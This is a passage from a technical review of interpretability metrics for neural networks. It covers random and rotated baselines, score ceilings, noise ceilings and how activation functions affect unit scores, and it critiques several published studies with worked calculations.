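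The drop might be smaller under a score that uses only extreme images, such as the MIS. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, the top image patches for a rotated unit that detects heads look quite consistent, and the weaker match appears only in the IoU over the whole dataset.

Rotation is a weaker control where a layer has no preferred axes. ReLU creates preferred axes because it acts on each unit separately, so rotating before it gives a different result from rotating after it. The residual stream of a transformer, the list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to, has no such step. The layers read it through weight matrices, and $(WQ^{\top})(Qx) = Wx$, so rotating the stream and adjusting the matrices leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Apart from small effects of normalisation and the optimiser, nothing in training favours the original axes over the rotated ones. Rotation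 should therefore barely change the average score, whether the layer's contents are simple or tangled (own argument). Comparing a convolutional layer with a residual stream by how much their scores drop under rotation would measure their alignment with the axes.

In a layer of $n$ units, a random rotation gives each old unit a typical weight of $1/\sqrt{n}$ in each new one, which is 1/16 for 256 units and 1/4 for 16 (own calculation). The narrower layer is mixed less thoroughly, so its rotated score may stay higher for that reason alone.

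### Image networks before and during training

Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs (passes through the training set) and computed the MIS after each one. The untrained network already scored above the chance level of 0.5, and the images that most activated its units showed a strong dependence on colour, as the formula for the first layer would suggest. The paper doesn't give the untrained network's exact score, but the plot that includes it has marks only from 0.75 to 0.90, in steps of 0.05, so the score must be above 0.70 (own reading). The average peaked at about 0.93 after one epoch, which is 0.43 above chance. At least 0.20 of that 0.43 was therefore present before training (own calculation).

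Most of the rise during the first epoch came from later layers, while the early layers showed no improvement at first. The average then declined for the rest of training as accuracy rose. Zimmermann and colleagues hypothesise that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, because these already help a little with classification (a blue image is more likely to show a fish), and later replaces them with more complex features that people find harder to decode. The images they examined for units whose MIS fell sharply between the second epoch and the last are consistent with this explanation.

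Network Dissection loosely supports this. In the Places205 AlexNet, Zhou and colleagues saw object and part detectors begin to emerge at about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each, a little over one pass through the dataset (own calculation). If the ResNet-50 develops at a similar pace, its MIS peaks when object detectors are only starting to form. The two networks differ in architecture and training data, so the timing may not carry over.

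A ResNet-50 stopped after one epoch would score higher on MIS than the same network fully trained. This complicates ranking networks, because a gap in MIS between two architectures may partly reflect how far each has moved beyond the simple features it learned early in training.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Some researchers use sparse autoencoders as a common basis for comparing networks, but these raise the same problem in language models. Rotation does not work as a control here, because an autoencoder can rotate its own weights to match and recover the same features (own argument). Randomising the network is the natural alternative.

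Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia, a family of language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the residual streams of the ordinary trained models and of three random versions:

- The model at initialisation, before any training.
- The trained model with every weight matrix replaced by Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance.
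- The same replacement, but with the trained token embeddings left in place (the embeddings are the vectors that stand for each token at the input).

They also built a control by feeding the trained model a new random vector at every token, so even two occurrences of the same word got unrelated vectors.

Heap and colleagues scored 100 features from each autoencoder with a variant of the description test, in which the judge sees passages with certain tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right places. The judge's AUROC is similar for trained and random models across sizes and layers, while the control stays near chance.

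The judge did not approve descriptions of noise, so the random models' features must be describable. In the published examples, one feature of the largest model at initialisation fires on "trainers", another on "papers" and another on "Fest". Such features can arise because a random network with fixed embeddings still gives every occurrence of a word the same starting vector, which the autoencoder can pick out several layers later.

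Heap and colleagues tested this idea by measuring how widely each feature's activation is spread over the vocabulary. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its top passages, the spread is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t.$$

Entropy is zero for a feature that fires on one token and $\log m$ for one that fires equally on $m$ tokens. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. Among the random models' features, higher entropy went with lower scores. An average over features does not show that some of the trained model's features had both high entropy and high scores, meaning they fired on many different words and still had a description that worked.

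The first version of the paper, from January 2025, said the result suggested that autoencoders offer limited insight into the computations a model has learned. The revised version makes a weaker claim, that autoencoders may well capture more in trained models but high average scores are not enough to show it. It also gives a possible reason for the similarity. If a layer's input is a sparse mixture $x = Dz$, where few entries of $z$ are active, then multiplying by a random matrix gives $Wx = (WD)z$, a mixture with the same sparse $z$. In toy experiments, random two-layer networks made some inputs look sparser.

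Other researchers who replied mostly accepted the measurements and blamed the scoring. In the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one contributor says that "fires on this token" is the easiest kind of description for a judge to apply. He also mentions a feature that tracks position in the text, which he would not expect from a random transformer. The discussion also quotes a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic trained an autoencoder on a one-layer model with random weights. The autoencoder found many single-token features. It also found features that fired on parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, but the researchers could not find sensible interpretations for these. They concluded that training creates richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone.

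These replies explain why the averages are similar, and the entropy results support them, but the averages are still an unreliable way to compare models. If two language models have different shares of single-token features, the one with more of them may score higher simply because those features are trivial. Comparing features of similar entropy would be a fairer test.

### Random parts inside the autoencoder

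Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each feature fires, and a decoder, which gives each feature the direction it adds to the reconstruction. In one baseline they froze the decoder at random directions, and in another they froze the encoder's directions. In a third, "soft-frozen" baseline, each decoder direction could move during training as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at or above 0.8.

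The table gives their results for one autoencoder design on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three training runs. Explained variance measures how well the autoencoder reconstructs the activations. Probing accuracy measures how well the single best feature identifies a concept. Chance is 0.5 for a feature chosen in advance. The editing score measures whether changing features alters one fact in the model's output without altering others.

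| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88 on a description test where chance is 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match full training and that current metrics cannot establish that features are meaningful.

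The claim is too strong as stated. The summary compares full training with the soft-frozen decoder on editing but with the frozen decoder on probing, and no single baseline comes close to full training on every measure. Across two language models and three layers, full training was significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing, even with only three runs each.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still turn by 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with almost any feature the network uses. By comparison, two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 (own calculation). More importantly for interpretability scores, both decoder baselines let the encoder learn. A description test depends only on when a feature fires, which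 the encoder determines, so a high score for a frozen decoder is not very surprising.

The relevant test is freezing the encoder, which clearly lowers the scores. Only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7, so training the encoder does make features easier to describe. Apart from a learned threshold, each feature of the frozen encoder is a random direction in a trained layer, much like a unit in the rotated AlexNet, and this result agrees with the AlexNet result.

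In probing, however, the best of 73,728 random features will match many concepts fairly well by luck, and Korznikov and colleagues themselves say that dictionary size alone can inflate this score. The metrics may also be too noisy to separate good autoencoders from bad ones. Chanin audited the standard suite in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and found that two of its metrics should not be used and that the others vary more between repeated evaluations than researchers had assumed. A tie between a random baseline and a trained autoencoder on such a metric is therefore weak evidence about the features.

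The evidence for image models is more limited. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and fully random autoencoders on four layers of CLIP's vision transformer, but they only inspected the images that activated rarely firing features and did not compute scores. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 showed clearer concepts, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous.

### Which baseline to subtract

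If the claim is that people can tell what a unit responds to, the right baseline is their score on material with no information about the unit, such as shuffled activations or uninformative example images. That score is a true floor and can serve as the chance level in the chance-corrected score.

An untrained network's score should not serve as a floor. The network's colour units are understandable, and treating them as noise can create a gap between two networks that are equally interpretable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two trained networks both score 0.85, but their untrained versions score 0.75 and 0.60. With the untrained score as the floor, the first gets $0.10/0.25 = 0.40$ and the second $0.25/0.40 = 0.63$. The trained units are equally easy to understand, but the first network gets a lower corrected score because its random filters respond more visibly to colour.

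A network with random weights is a suitable baseline for testing the claim that training made the units understandable. For every architecture, the experimenter should report the untrained score next to the trained one and describe what the units in each network respond to. The descriptions are needed because the average score can hardly change even when training replaces easily understood colour detectors with features that are more useful but harder to understand. It also helps to test both the original initialisation and random weights rescaled to match the trained ones, because Heap and colleagues found that the rescaled versions resembled the trained models more closely on standard autoencoder metrics.

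A rotated basis is a suitable baseline for the claim that a layer's own units are better to study than arbitrary mixtures of them. The report should again include both counts, averaged over several random rotations, and only for layers where something like a ReLU gives the axes a meaning. For claims about an autoencoder's features, a frozen encoder tests whether learning the directions helped, and a randomised network tests whether the features depend on anything the network learned. An autoencoder can pass the first test and fail the second, because it may have learned to find words already present in the input.

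## Do the ends of the scale mean the same thing for every network?

Correcting a score for chance requires a ceiling as well as a floor. Many interpretability scores nominally range from 0 to 1, but for many units no label or description could reach 1.

### Ceilings from area and frequency

Suppose a unit's mask covers a share $a$ of the scored pixels and a concept covers a share $c$. The two masks can share at most the smaller area, and together they cover at least the larger one, so (own derivation)

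$$\mathrm{IoU}_{\max} = \frac{\min(a,c)}{\max(a,c)}.$$

The highest possible IoU is 1 only if the unit's mask and the concept cover equal areas. Network Dissection limits the mask to the 0.5% of pixels where the unit fires most strongly, whatever the unit responds to. If a unit responds only to sky and sky covers 10% of the pixels, every pixel in the mask is correct, but the IoU is 0.05.

With $a = 0.005$, the ceiling at $c = 12.5\%$ is exactly 0.04, the value a unit must exceed to count as a detector. No unit can therefore be a detector for a concept that covers 12.5% or more of the scored pixels. Concepts that cover 0.02% or less are also out of reach, because the mask is then at least 25 times larger than the concept. Between these limits, how good a given IoU is depends heavily on how many pixels the concept covers. For a unit that scores 0.05 on a concept covering 0.5% of the pixels,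 chance is 0.0025, the ceiling is 1 and the chance-corrected score is 0.05. For a unit with the same IoU on a concept covering 5%, chance is 0.0046, the ceiling is 0.10 and the corrected score is 0.48 (own calculation).

Two networks have the same ceiling for the same concept, so this problem affects a comparison only when their units match different concepts, such as when one network has many units for walls and sky and the other has many for lamps and doorknobs.

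The 12.5% limit also assumes that the unit fires equally often in every category of image, because the IoU sums cover only one category at a time. If texture images made up a tenth of all pixels, a unit that fired only on them would cover 5% of their area. Its IoU ceiling for a texture covering 2% of that area would be 0.40, against 0.25 for a unit that fires equally often in every category (own calculation). Setting each unit's threshold so that it fires as often as the concept occurs ($a = c$) would equalise the area ceilings, but the chance level would then be $c/(2-c)$, which grows with the size of the concept.

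Correlation has a similar limit when both variables are yes-or-no. Let a unit fire on a share $a$ of passages and let its description apply to a share $c$, with $a \le c$. Their covariance is the share of passages where both happen, minus $ac$. Since both can happen on at most a share $a$, dividing by the two standard deviations gives (own derivation)

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-c)}{c(1-a)}}.$$

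With rates of 1% and 5%, the correlation between the unit and the description is at most 0.44. Its minimum is −0.02, far from −1, and occurs when the two never coincide.

The table gives the limits for the same two rates (own calculations). AUROC here uses the concept as the correct label and counts ties as half.

| Score | Ceiling for $a \le c$ | Chance at 1% and 5% | Ceiling at 1% and 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
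| IoU | $a/c$ | 0.008 | 0.20 |
| F1 | $2a/(a+c)$ | 0.017 | 0.33 |
| Correlation | $\sqrt{a(1-c)/(c(1-a))}$ | 0 | 0.44 |
| Cosine similarity of yes/no vectors | $\sqrt{a/c}$ | 0.022 | 0.45 |
| Accuracy over all inputs | $1-(c-a)$ | 0.941 | 0.960 |
| AUROC of a yes/no activation | $1/2 + a/(2c)$ | 0.5 | 0.60 |

Accuracy has a usable range of only 0.019. AUROC can again reach 1 if the activation is graded, because a ranking can then place every image with the concept above every image without it.

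Even with graded values, the ordinary correlation reaches 1 only if one variable is a straight-line function of the other. If a unit's activations follow an exponential distribution, with many small values and a long tail, and a judge spreads its ratings evenly over the scale, a perfect ordering of the inputs gives a correlation of only 0.87 (own calculation). A rank correlation would avoid this.

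These caps are fair when the describer was free to choose a narrower description. A description that applies five times as often as the unit fires is then too broad, and it should score below one that fits exactly. The caps distort a comparison when something else sets the rates, such as the half-percent threshold, a list of labels with no narrower entry, or a judge that too readily marks a description as applying.

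### Scores whose range depends on the judge

The ends of the scale for a score based on vector similarity depend on the model that produces the vectors. Colin and colleagues' plausibility scores for people's descriptions range only from 0.13 to 0.35, which they attribute to CLIP's "modality gap". CLIP places texts and images in separate regions of its vector space, so even an excellent caption stays far from its picture. The upper figure, 0.35, is the highest score observed, and a better description might exceed it.

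Six other image-and-text models also scored the same participants' descriptions, using the same images. For the supervised transformer ViT-B, the median was 0.273 with the original scorer, 0.396 with BLIP and 0.054 with SigLIP2. Percentage gaps between networks are just as unstable. ViT-B's median was 8% above that of the lowest-scoring network with CLIP, and about four and a half times as high with SigLIP2 (own calculation). Neither figure measures how much more understandable ViT-B is, because neither scale has its chance level at zero.

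The ordering of the networks varied less between scorers than the values did. Among the five networks of equal size, all seven scorers ranked ViT-B first and SigLIP last. The evidence on whether a scorer favours features from its own family is mixed. CLIP ranked third of six networks with the original CLIP scorer but fifth with BLIP, while SigLIP stayed last among the five even when SigLIP did the scoring.

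The chance level for plausibility can vary between networks, even though one fixed scorer judges them all in a shared space. Colin and colleagues argue that this scorer makes a correction for chance unnecessary, but it only keeps the units of measurement the same. If most of a network's features fire on animals, a description taken from the wrong feature will often mention an animal and fit fairly well. The six medians span only 0.021, so a difference of 0.01 in chance levels would account for about half the spread (own calculation). Shuffling the descriptions among the features within each network would measure its chance level, and the data for this already exist.

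The Monosemanticity Score, which Pach and colleagues introduced in 2025, does without descriptions. An image encoder turns each input into a vector, and the score is the average similarity between pairs of inputs, with more weight on pairs that both activate the unit strongly. If $\tilde a_i$ is the unit's activation on input $i$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of inputs $i$ and $j$, then

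$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \tilde a_i \tilde a_j\, s_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j} \tilde a_i \tilde a_j}.$$

If the activations are unrelated to the inputs, the weights make no difference on average and the score is about the mean similarity of all pairs. This chance level depends on the encoder and the probe dataset, and would be high for a narrow collection such as chest X-rays. The ceiling depends on the concept. A perfect dog detector scores the average similarity between two dog pictures. The equivalent score for a perfect detector of red things may be barely above chance if the encoder is not very sensitive to colour (own argument).

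Scores of 0.075 and 0.201 therefore mean little without the average score for random pairs. If that average is 0.07 for both units, the first unit scores close to chance and the second well above it. If the scores come from different datasets, where random pairs average 0.07 and 0.19 respectively, both units score close to chance.

Different scores also give conflicting results for a single layer. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) split each unit into several subunits whose activations add up exactly to the original unit's activation. They test this method on the last layer of the vision transformer DINOv2, alongside ten other ways of rewriting the layer, and also report scores for the original layer. The original layer gets 36.2 on a coherence score, which measures how similar a unit's top inputs are, and 10.5 on a simulation score, which measures how well a single concept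 predicts the unit's activation over the whole probe dataset. A panel of three vision-language models ranks the original layer 9th of the 12 candidates.

The gap between 36.2 and 10.5 doesn't mean the units are more coherent than predictable, because the two scales have different floors and ceilings. The rankings are easier to compare, and they differ too. The original layer ranks 8th on coherence and 11th on simulation. A factorisation method called Semi-NMF ranks 1st with the panel, 5th on coherence and 7th on simulation.

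The coherence score has a further problem when used to compare networks. Bağcı and colleagues compute it from the model's own internal representation, which is the same for all candidates within one layer. Two networks have different representations, and a network that gives all images similar vectors would get a high score even for randomly chosen inputs. In the panel's ranking, twelve indistinguishable candidates would each average 6.5, but adding another candidate changes the ranks, so ranks from different sets of candidates can't be compared.

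### Saturation and harder queries

A test saturates when it is so easy that good and very good units get the same score. The MIS uses extreme queries, and Zimmermann and colleagues find that the 95th percentile of unit scores is similar across their 835 models, at about 0.95. They also picked the 42 units with the highest MIS in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. These units averaged 0.99, and human participants did about as well on them.

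Differences between the models' averages come mostly from the lower end of the scale. In the models with the most variable units, the scores form two clusters, one in the usual range and one slightly above 0.5. If good units average 0.90 and bad ones 0.55, a network with 29% bad units averages 0.80 (own calculation), 0.10 below a network with none. That is about the gap between the best and worst of the 835 models. We can learn something from such a gap about how many units nobody can make sense of, but almost nothing about how clear the rest are.

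The sigmoid in the MIS formula adds to the compression. If a similarity difference gives a score of 0.90, doubling that difference raises the score only to 0.99 (own calculation).

Harder queries spread out the scores of the most interpretable units. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* repeated the human task on ResNet-50 and on a ResNet-50 trained with CLIP's method, taking the queries from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of activation while keeping the example images at the extremes. Accuracy dropped sharply at the 99th percentile and kept falling at the lower ones. When the examples were synthetic images instead of photographs, accuracy was already close to 50% at the 99th percentile.

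About 12,800 of the 1.28 million training images activate the unit more strongly than the 99th percentile (own calculation), so that percentile is less extreme than it sounds. Nearly every unit became harder to interpret, but the size of the drop was largely unrelated to the unit's score on the easy task. The easy score is therefore a poor guide to which units people understand more broadly. It is unknown whether that score ranks architectures correctly, because both networks in this experiment were ResNet-50s.

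The harder task would be unfair if a unit responded to one thing at its extreme and to another at moderate levels, because the examples would then illustrate the wrong thing. To check this, the study plotted the activations of 15 GoogLeNet units and found a single smooth peak for each, with no separate bump at the highest activations. This is weak evidence that the task is fair, because two concepts can blend into one smooth distribution and GoogLeNet was not one of the two networks in the experiment.

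Changing the queries also changes both ends of the scale. With less extreme queries, elimination should work less often and the baseline should fall towards 50%, so an experimenter who uses them has to measure the baseline again.

The highest achievable score can fall to chance for a unit that is active on fewer than 1% of images and outputs zero otherwise. Its 99th-percentile query doesn't activate it, so the "correct" and "incorrect" images tie at zero, and even someone who understands the unit perfectly can only guess (own argument). A harder test could therefore make a network full of such units look much worse without measuring how interpretable they are. One remedy is to take the queries from fixed percentiles of the images that activate the unit.

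### Noise ceilings

Measurement error in a score limits how well another score can predict it, and this limit is called the noise ceiling. For the MIS on single units, the published ceiling is 0.82 and the correlation with human scores is 0.80. About 30 people judged each unit. If their true accuracy on a unit is 80%, the observed share of correct answers has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/30} = 0.073$.

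Write $\sigma_u$ for the spread of true scores between units and $\sigma_e$ for this sampling error. A predictor that knew every true score would correlate with the observed ones at

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_e^2}}.$$

With $\sigma_u = 0.10$ this gives 0.81, close to the published ceiling. With $\sigma_u = 0.15$, the spread between units in the pilot for the human study, it gives 0.90 (own calculation). The MIS therefore captures almost everything that can be predicted if $\sigma_u$ is 0.10, but has room to improve if it is 0.15.

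The published estimate doesn't show which case applies. Zimmermann and colleagues describe simulating 30 answers per unit, using the unit's observed human score as the probability that each answer is correct, and then correlating the results with the MIS. As described, this procedure adds more noise to scores that are already noisy, so the correlation should come out below 0.80. They presumably left a step out of the description. One of their captions also gives the ceiling as 0.80 instead of 0.82.

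The highest correlation the MIS can reach with human scores depends on how widely a network's true scores spread. With 30 answers per unit, this ceiling is 0.90 for a network whose true scores spread by 0.15, but 0.57 for one whose scores spread by only 0.05 (own calculation). The MIS would therefore correlate less well with human scores on the second network even if it were equally accurate on both. A fair comparison between networks divides each correlation by that network's ceiling or compares the average errors directly.

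Averaging over many units removes most of the noise, so correlations across models are higher but less informative. Zimmermann and colleagues replaced DreamSim with two older similarity measures, LPIPS and DISTS. The correlation with human judgments fell from 0.80 to about 0.5 and 0.7 across single units, but stayed at 0.98 or 0.99 across models. Agreement on the averages of a handful of models is therefore a very weak test of whether a program can tell understandable units from obscure ones.

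### The localizability score

Colin and colleagues designed their click test to have the same chance level for every feature. They score clicks against a heatmap made with RISE, a method that hides random parts of the image, records how the feature's activation changes and combines the results.

The score compares the clicked pixel with the rest of the heatmap. Let $p$ be the share of pixels whose value is no higher than that of the clicked one, and let $p_\mu$ be the same share for the heatmap's mean value. Then

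$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu}, & p < p_\mu, \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu}, & p \ge p_\mu. \end{cases}$$

This is Colin and colleagues' formula with the first line simplified. A click on the coldest pixel scores about 0, a click on the hottest scores 1, and a click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5, which they call chance.

A random click doesn't score 0.5 on average, though. Suppose someone clicks anywhere in the image with equal probability. With probability $p_\mu$ the click lands on a below-average pixel, where scores spread evenly from 0 to 0.5 and average 0.25. With probability $1 - p_\mu$ it lands on an above-average pixel, where scores average 0.75. The expected score is (own derivation)

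$$E[s] = 0.25\,p_\mu + 0.75\,(1 - p_\mu) = 0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu.$$

A random click's average score equals 0.5 only if half the pixels lie below the mean. In the heatmap of a focal feature, a small hot spot pulls the mean above the value of most pixels. If 90% of the pixels are below the mean ($p_\mu = 0.90$), a random click averages 0.30. For a diffuse feature with $p_\mu = 0.55$, it averages 0.475.

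The formula is therefore biased against focal features, whose floor is lower. If a focal and a diffuse feature both score 0.80, and the ceiling is 1 for both, their chance-corrected scores are 0.71 and 0.62 (own calculation). Colin and colleagues report that networks with more focal features get higher localizability scores. Under random clicking, the bias would lower those networks' scores, so it can't explain the finding. They also report medians instead of means, which changes the floors but still leaves focal features with the lower one. The median random click scores $0.25/p_\mu$ when $p_\mu$ is at least 0.5, which gives 0.28 for the focal example and 0.45 for the diffuse one.

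The derivation assumes that clicks are uniform and that few pixels share a value. Colin and colleagues smooth the heatmaps, which makes exact ties unlikely. If all the below-average pixels did have the same value, each would score 0.5, and a random click on the focal feature would average 0.525 instead of 0.30.

Uniform clicking is the more doubtful assumption. People who don't know what a feature represents will probably click on the main object or near the centre. If heatmaps also tend to peak there, the real floor is higher than the formula gives, and it could differ between networks.

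The plain percentile $p$ would have solved part of the problem, because a uniform random click averages 0.5 on it for every heatmap. But it also gives some misses high scores. On the focal feature above, a click at the 85th percentile lands outside the hot spot and still scores 0.85, compared with 0.47 under the published formula. No single rescaling of this kind can both give a score of 0.5 the same meaning for every click, as the published formula does, and keep the random-click average at 0.5 for every heatmap, unless the mean equals the median (own argument).

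A score of 1 is also practically unattainable, since it requires hitting the hottest pixel. Colin and colleagues provide a rough estimate of a realistic ceiling by taking the hottest point according to a second heatmap method, HSIC, and scoring it as if it were a click on the RISE map. The median scores for the six networks ranged from 0.889 to 0.949. When they scored the human clicks against HSIC maps instead, the networks' scores dropped by between 0.06 and 0.14, so the choice of heatmap affects some networks' scores more than twice as much as others'.

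The existing clicks could provide a better floor than any formula. For each feature, an experimenter would score that feature's heatmap against clicks that participants made on the same image for other features, or on other images if there are no such clicks. These clicks would still reflect people's habits of aiming at the centre and at large objects, but not any knowledge of the feature. The average score, computed separately for each network, would be the chance level for the correction.

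## How do sparse and dense activations change the score?

A unit's activation rate is the share of inputs or positions on which it is active. This rate affects the chance level and the ceiling of most scores. It also matters before scoring, because setting a threshold or finding the images that activate the unit least only works if the unit's outputs can be ranked meaningfully. The activation function largely determines whether they can.

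### Four kinds of unit

A ReLU unit outputs $\max(0, z)$, where $z$ is the unit's weighted sum. GELU, a common choice in transformers, outputs $z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. For large positive $z$, the output is close to $z$. As $z$ decreases from zero, the output falls to about −0.17 near $z = -0.75$ and then rises back towards zero.

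A gated unit computes two weighted sums, a gate $g$ and a value $v$, and outputs $\phi(g)\,v$. In ReGLU, $\phi$ is ReLU, and in SwiGLU it is the smooth function $g/(1+e^{-g})$. Because $v$ can be negative, a gated unit can produce large outputs of either sign.

A TopK layer keeps the $K$ largest outputs of the whole layer and sets the others to zero, so whether a unit fires depends on the other units' outputs as well as its own.

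### Thresholds and ties

Network Dissection sets each unit's threshold $T$ so that the unit exceeds it at 0.5% of positions. If a ReLU unit fires at only 0.3% of positions, no threshold meets this condition exactly, and the 99.5% quantile of the unit's outputs is zero. Zhou and colleagues' published formula for the mask selects every pixel at or above $T$. Since ReLU outputs are never negative, a threshold of zero makes the mask cover every image completely.

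The IoU of such a mask with any concept is the share of scored pixels that the concept covers. Every pixel in Broden carries one of eleven colour names, so the most common colour covers at least 1/11 of the pixels, or 9%, and passes the 0.04 cut-off. Every unit that fires at less than 0.5% of positions would therefore count as a detector, and all of them would get the same label, the concept that covers the most pixels (own derivation). This would add at most one unique detector but could add hundreds of labelled units.

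In the sentence around the formula, the mask is the regions where the activation "exceeds" the threshold, which would exclude the zeros. Anyone who reuses the method should check which comparison the released code makes and count the units whose threshold is zero. Even a strict comparison treats these units differently, because when the scorer enlarges the activation map by interpolation, a single active position surrounded by zeros becomes a patch of positive values with up to four times its area. A unit active at 0.3% of positions could then mark up to 1.2% of the pixels, while other units mark about 0.5% (own calculation).

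In a TopK layer, most units usually have a threshold of zero. If 8 of 8,192 units fire at each position, the average activation rate is 0.1%. The rates add up to 8, so at most 1,600 units can reach 0.5%. The remaining units, at least 80% of the layer, would have a threshold of zero (own calculation).

In the forced-choice task, ties at zero make the choice of the least activating images arbitrary. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* divides its candidate examples into nine groups by rank and draws one image per trial from each group, so that all trials cover a similar range of activations. Tied images have no meaningful rank, so the choice among them depends on how the software breaks ties.

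Breaking ties at random would give an ordinary sample of images, which participants would learn little from. Breaking them by file order could be much worse. ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per class, so if the files are stored by class, the 200 "least activating" images could all show the same kind of fish. The wrong query would then also show that fish, and a participant could solve every trial by elimination without learning anything about the unit (own argument). The problem is probably small in the published study, because many of its units come from convolution and normalisation layers, where negative values have not yet been set to zero.

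GELU avoids exact ties, but its negative outputs don't follow the order of $z$. At $z = -5$ the output is about −0.000001, which ranks above the −0.17 at $z = -0.75$. Inputs with a strongly negative $z$ therefore rank above inputs with a mildly negative $z$, and the latter fall at the bottom of the ranking (own argument).

A gated unit's lowest outputs come from inputs that open the gate and make the value strongly negative. These inputs can share a clear theme, opposite to that of the inputs that excite the unit. Participants can then use both themes to eliminate the wrong answer, so experimenters comparing gated units with ReLU units should expect different baselines and measure both.

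### The same errors at different activation rates

Imagine a judge who uses a unit's description to mark inputs. The judge marks 90% of the inputs on which the unit is active (the hit rate) and 5% of the inputs on which it is silent (the false-alarm rate). Precision is the share of marked inputs on which the unit is really active. At activation rate $a$ it is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.9\,a}{0.9\,a + 0.05\,(1-a)}.$$

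The table applies the same two error rates to units with different activation rates (own calculations).

| Score | $a$ = 0.1% | $a$ = 1% | $a$ = 20% | $a$ = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.018 | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| IoU | 0.018 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| F1 | 0.035 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Correlation | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| AUROC | 0.925 | 0.925 | 0.925 | 0.925 |

For the rarest unit, more than 98% of the marked inputs are false alarms because there are so many silent inputs for the judge to mislabel. Correcting for chance barely helps. Chance precision equals the activation rate $a$, so the corrected values are 0.017 at an activation rate of 0.1% and 0.77 at 20%. To reach a precision of 0.82 on the rarest unit, the judge would need a false-alarm rate of 0.02%, which is 250 times lower than its current rate.

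For a yes-or-no judgement, AUROC depends only on the two error rates. It is the average of the hit rate and the share of inputs that don't activate the channel and that the judge leaves unmarked, which here is (0.90 + 0.95)/2 = 0.925.

The right score depends on the purpose. Precision is the right measure for predicting when a unit will fire in ordinary use, and the description of the rare unit is nearly useless for that. Precision is a poor choice for comparing networks, because a network with sparser units will score lower even if people understand its units equally well. Publishing the hit rate and the false-alarm rate would serve both purposes, since readers could then compute precision at any activation rate.

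Many tests show the judge equal numbers of active and silent inputs, which sets every unit's activation rate to 50%, as in the last column of the table. This makes units with different rates easier to compare, but it hides the false alarms that dominate in practice. A small balanced test also can't distinguish a good false-alarm rate from a bad one for a rare unit. With 100 units and 10 silent inputs each, a false-alarm rate of 0.02% would produce an average of 0.2 errors in total, and a rate of 0.1% would produce one (own calculation).

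### INVERT and ranking without a threshold

INVERT, Bykov and colleagues' method for labelling units by AUROC, needs no threshold because it uses only the order of the activations. Two units therefore get the same score if one is a stretched or squashed version of the other. INVERT also needs labels only for whole images, without outlines. *CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating written descriptions of units, still lists the need for a labelled dataset as a limitation, and notes that INVERT takes more computation than CLIP-Dissect, which matches units to words using CLIP.

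Bykov and colleagues tested INVERT on output units, whose correct labels are known. On two networks that outline objects, INVERT and Network Dissection did about equally well. INVERT labeled 98.8% of units correctly on the first network and Network Dissection 95.1%, and both labeled 95.2% correctly on the second. On three ImageNet classifiers, INVERT found the correct label for 73% to 87% of the units and Network Dissection for only 19% to 20%. The ImageNet comparison is less fair to Network Dissection, because it was designed for units that produce a map and a classifier's output unit produces one number per image.

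INVERT's preference for rare concepts can strongly affect the score. For one unit of the convolutional network ResNet-18, the best label is "recreational vehicle or trailer truck or garbage truck", which applies to 0.3% of the images and has an AUROC of 0.96. When Bykov and colleagues required labels to apply to at least 0.5% of the images, the same unit's best label scored 0.92, and with a 1% minimum it scored 0.82. A gap of 0.1 between two networks therefore means little unless their labels apply to similar shares of the images.

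Even with a score of 0.96, most of the images that activate the unit most strongly could be false alarms. The three vehicle classes make up only 150 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. If activations for these images and for all others follow normal distributions with equal spread, only about 50 of the unit's 150 most activating images would show one of the three vehicles (own calculation).

AUROC can also be too low for a sparse unit. A ReLU unit that fires on 10% of dog images and on nothing else has perfect precision for "dog" but an AUROC of only 0.55, because the other dog images tie at zero with all the non-dog images. A GELU or linear unit with slightly higher outputs for those remaining dog images than for non-dog images would score much better with the same label (own argument).

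### The class selectivity index

Another common score compares a unit's mean activation on its preferred class, $m_1$, with its mean on all other classes, $m_2$:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{m_1 + m_2}.$$

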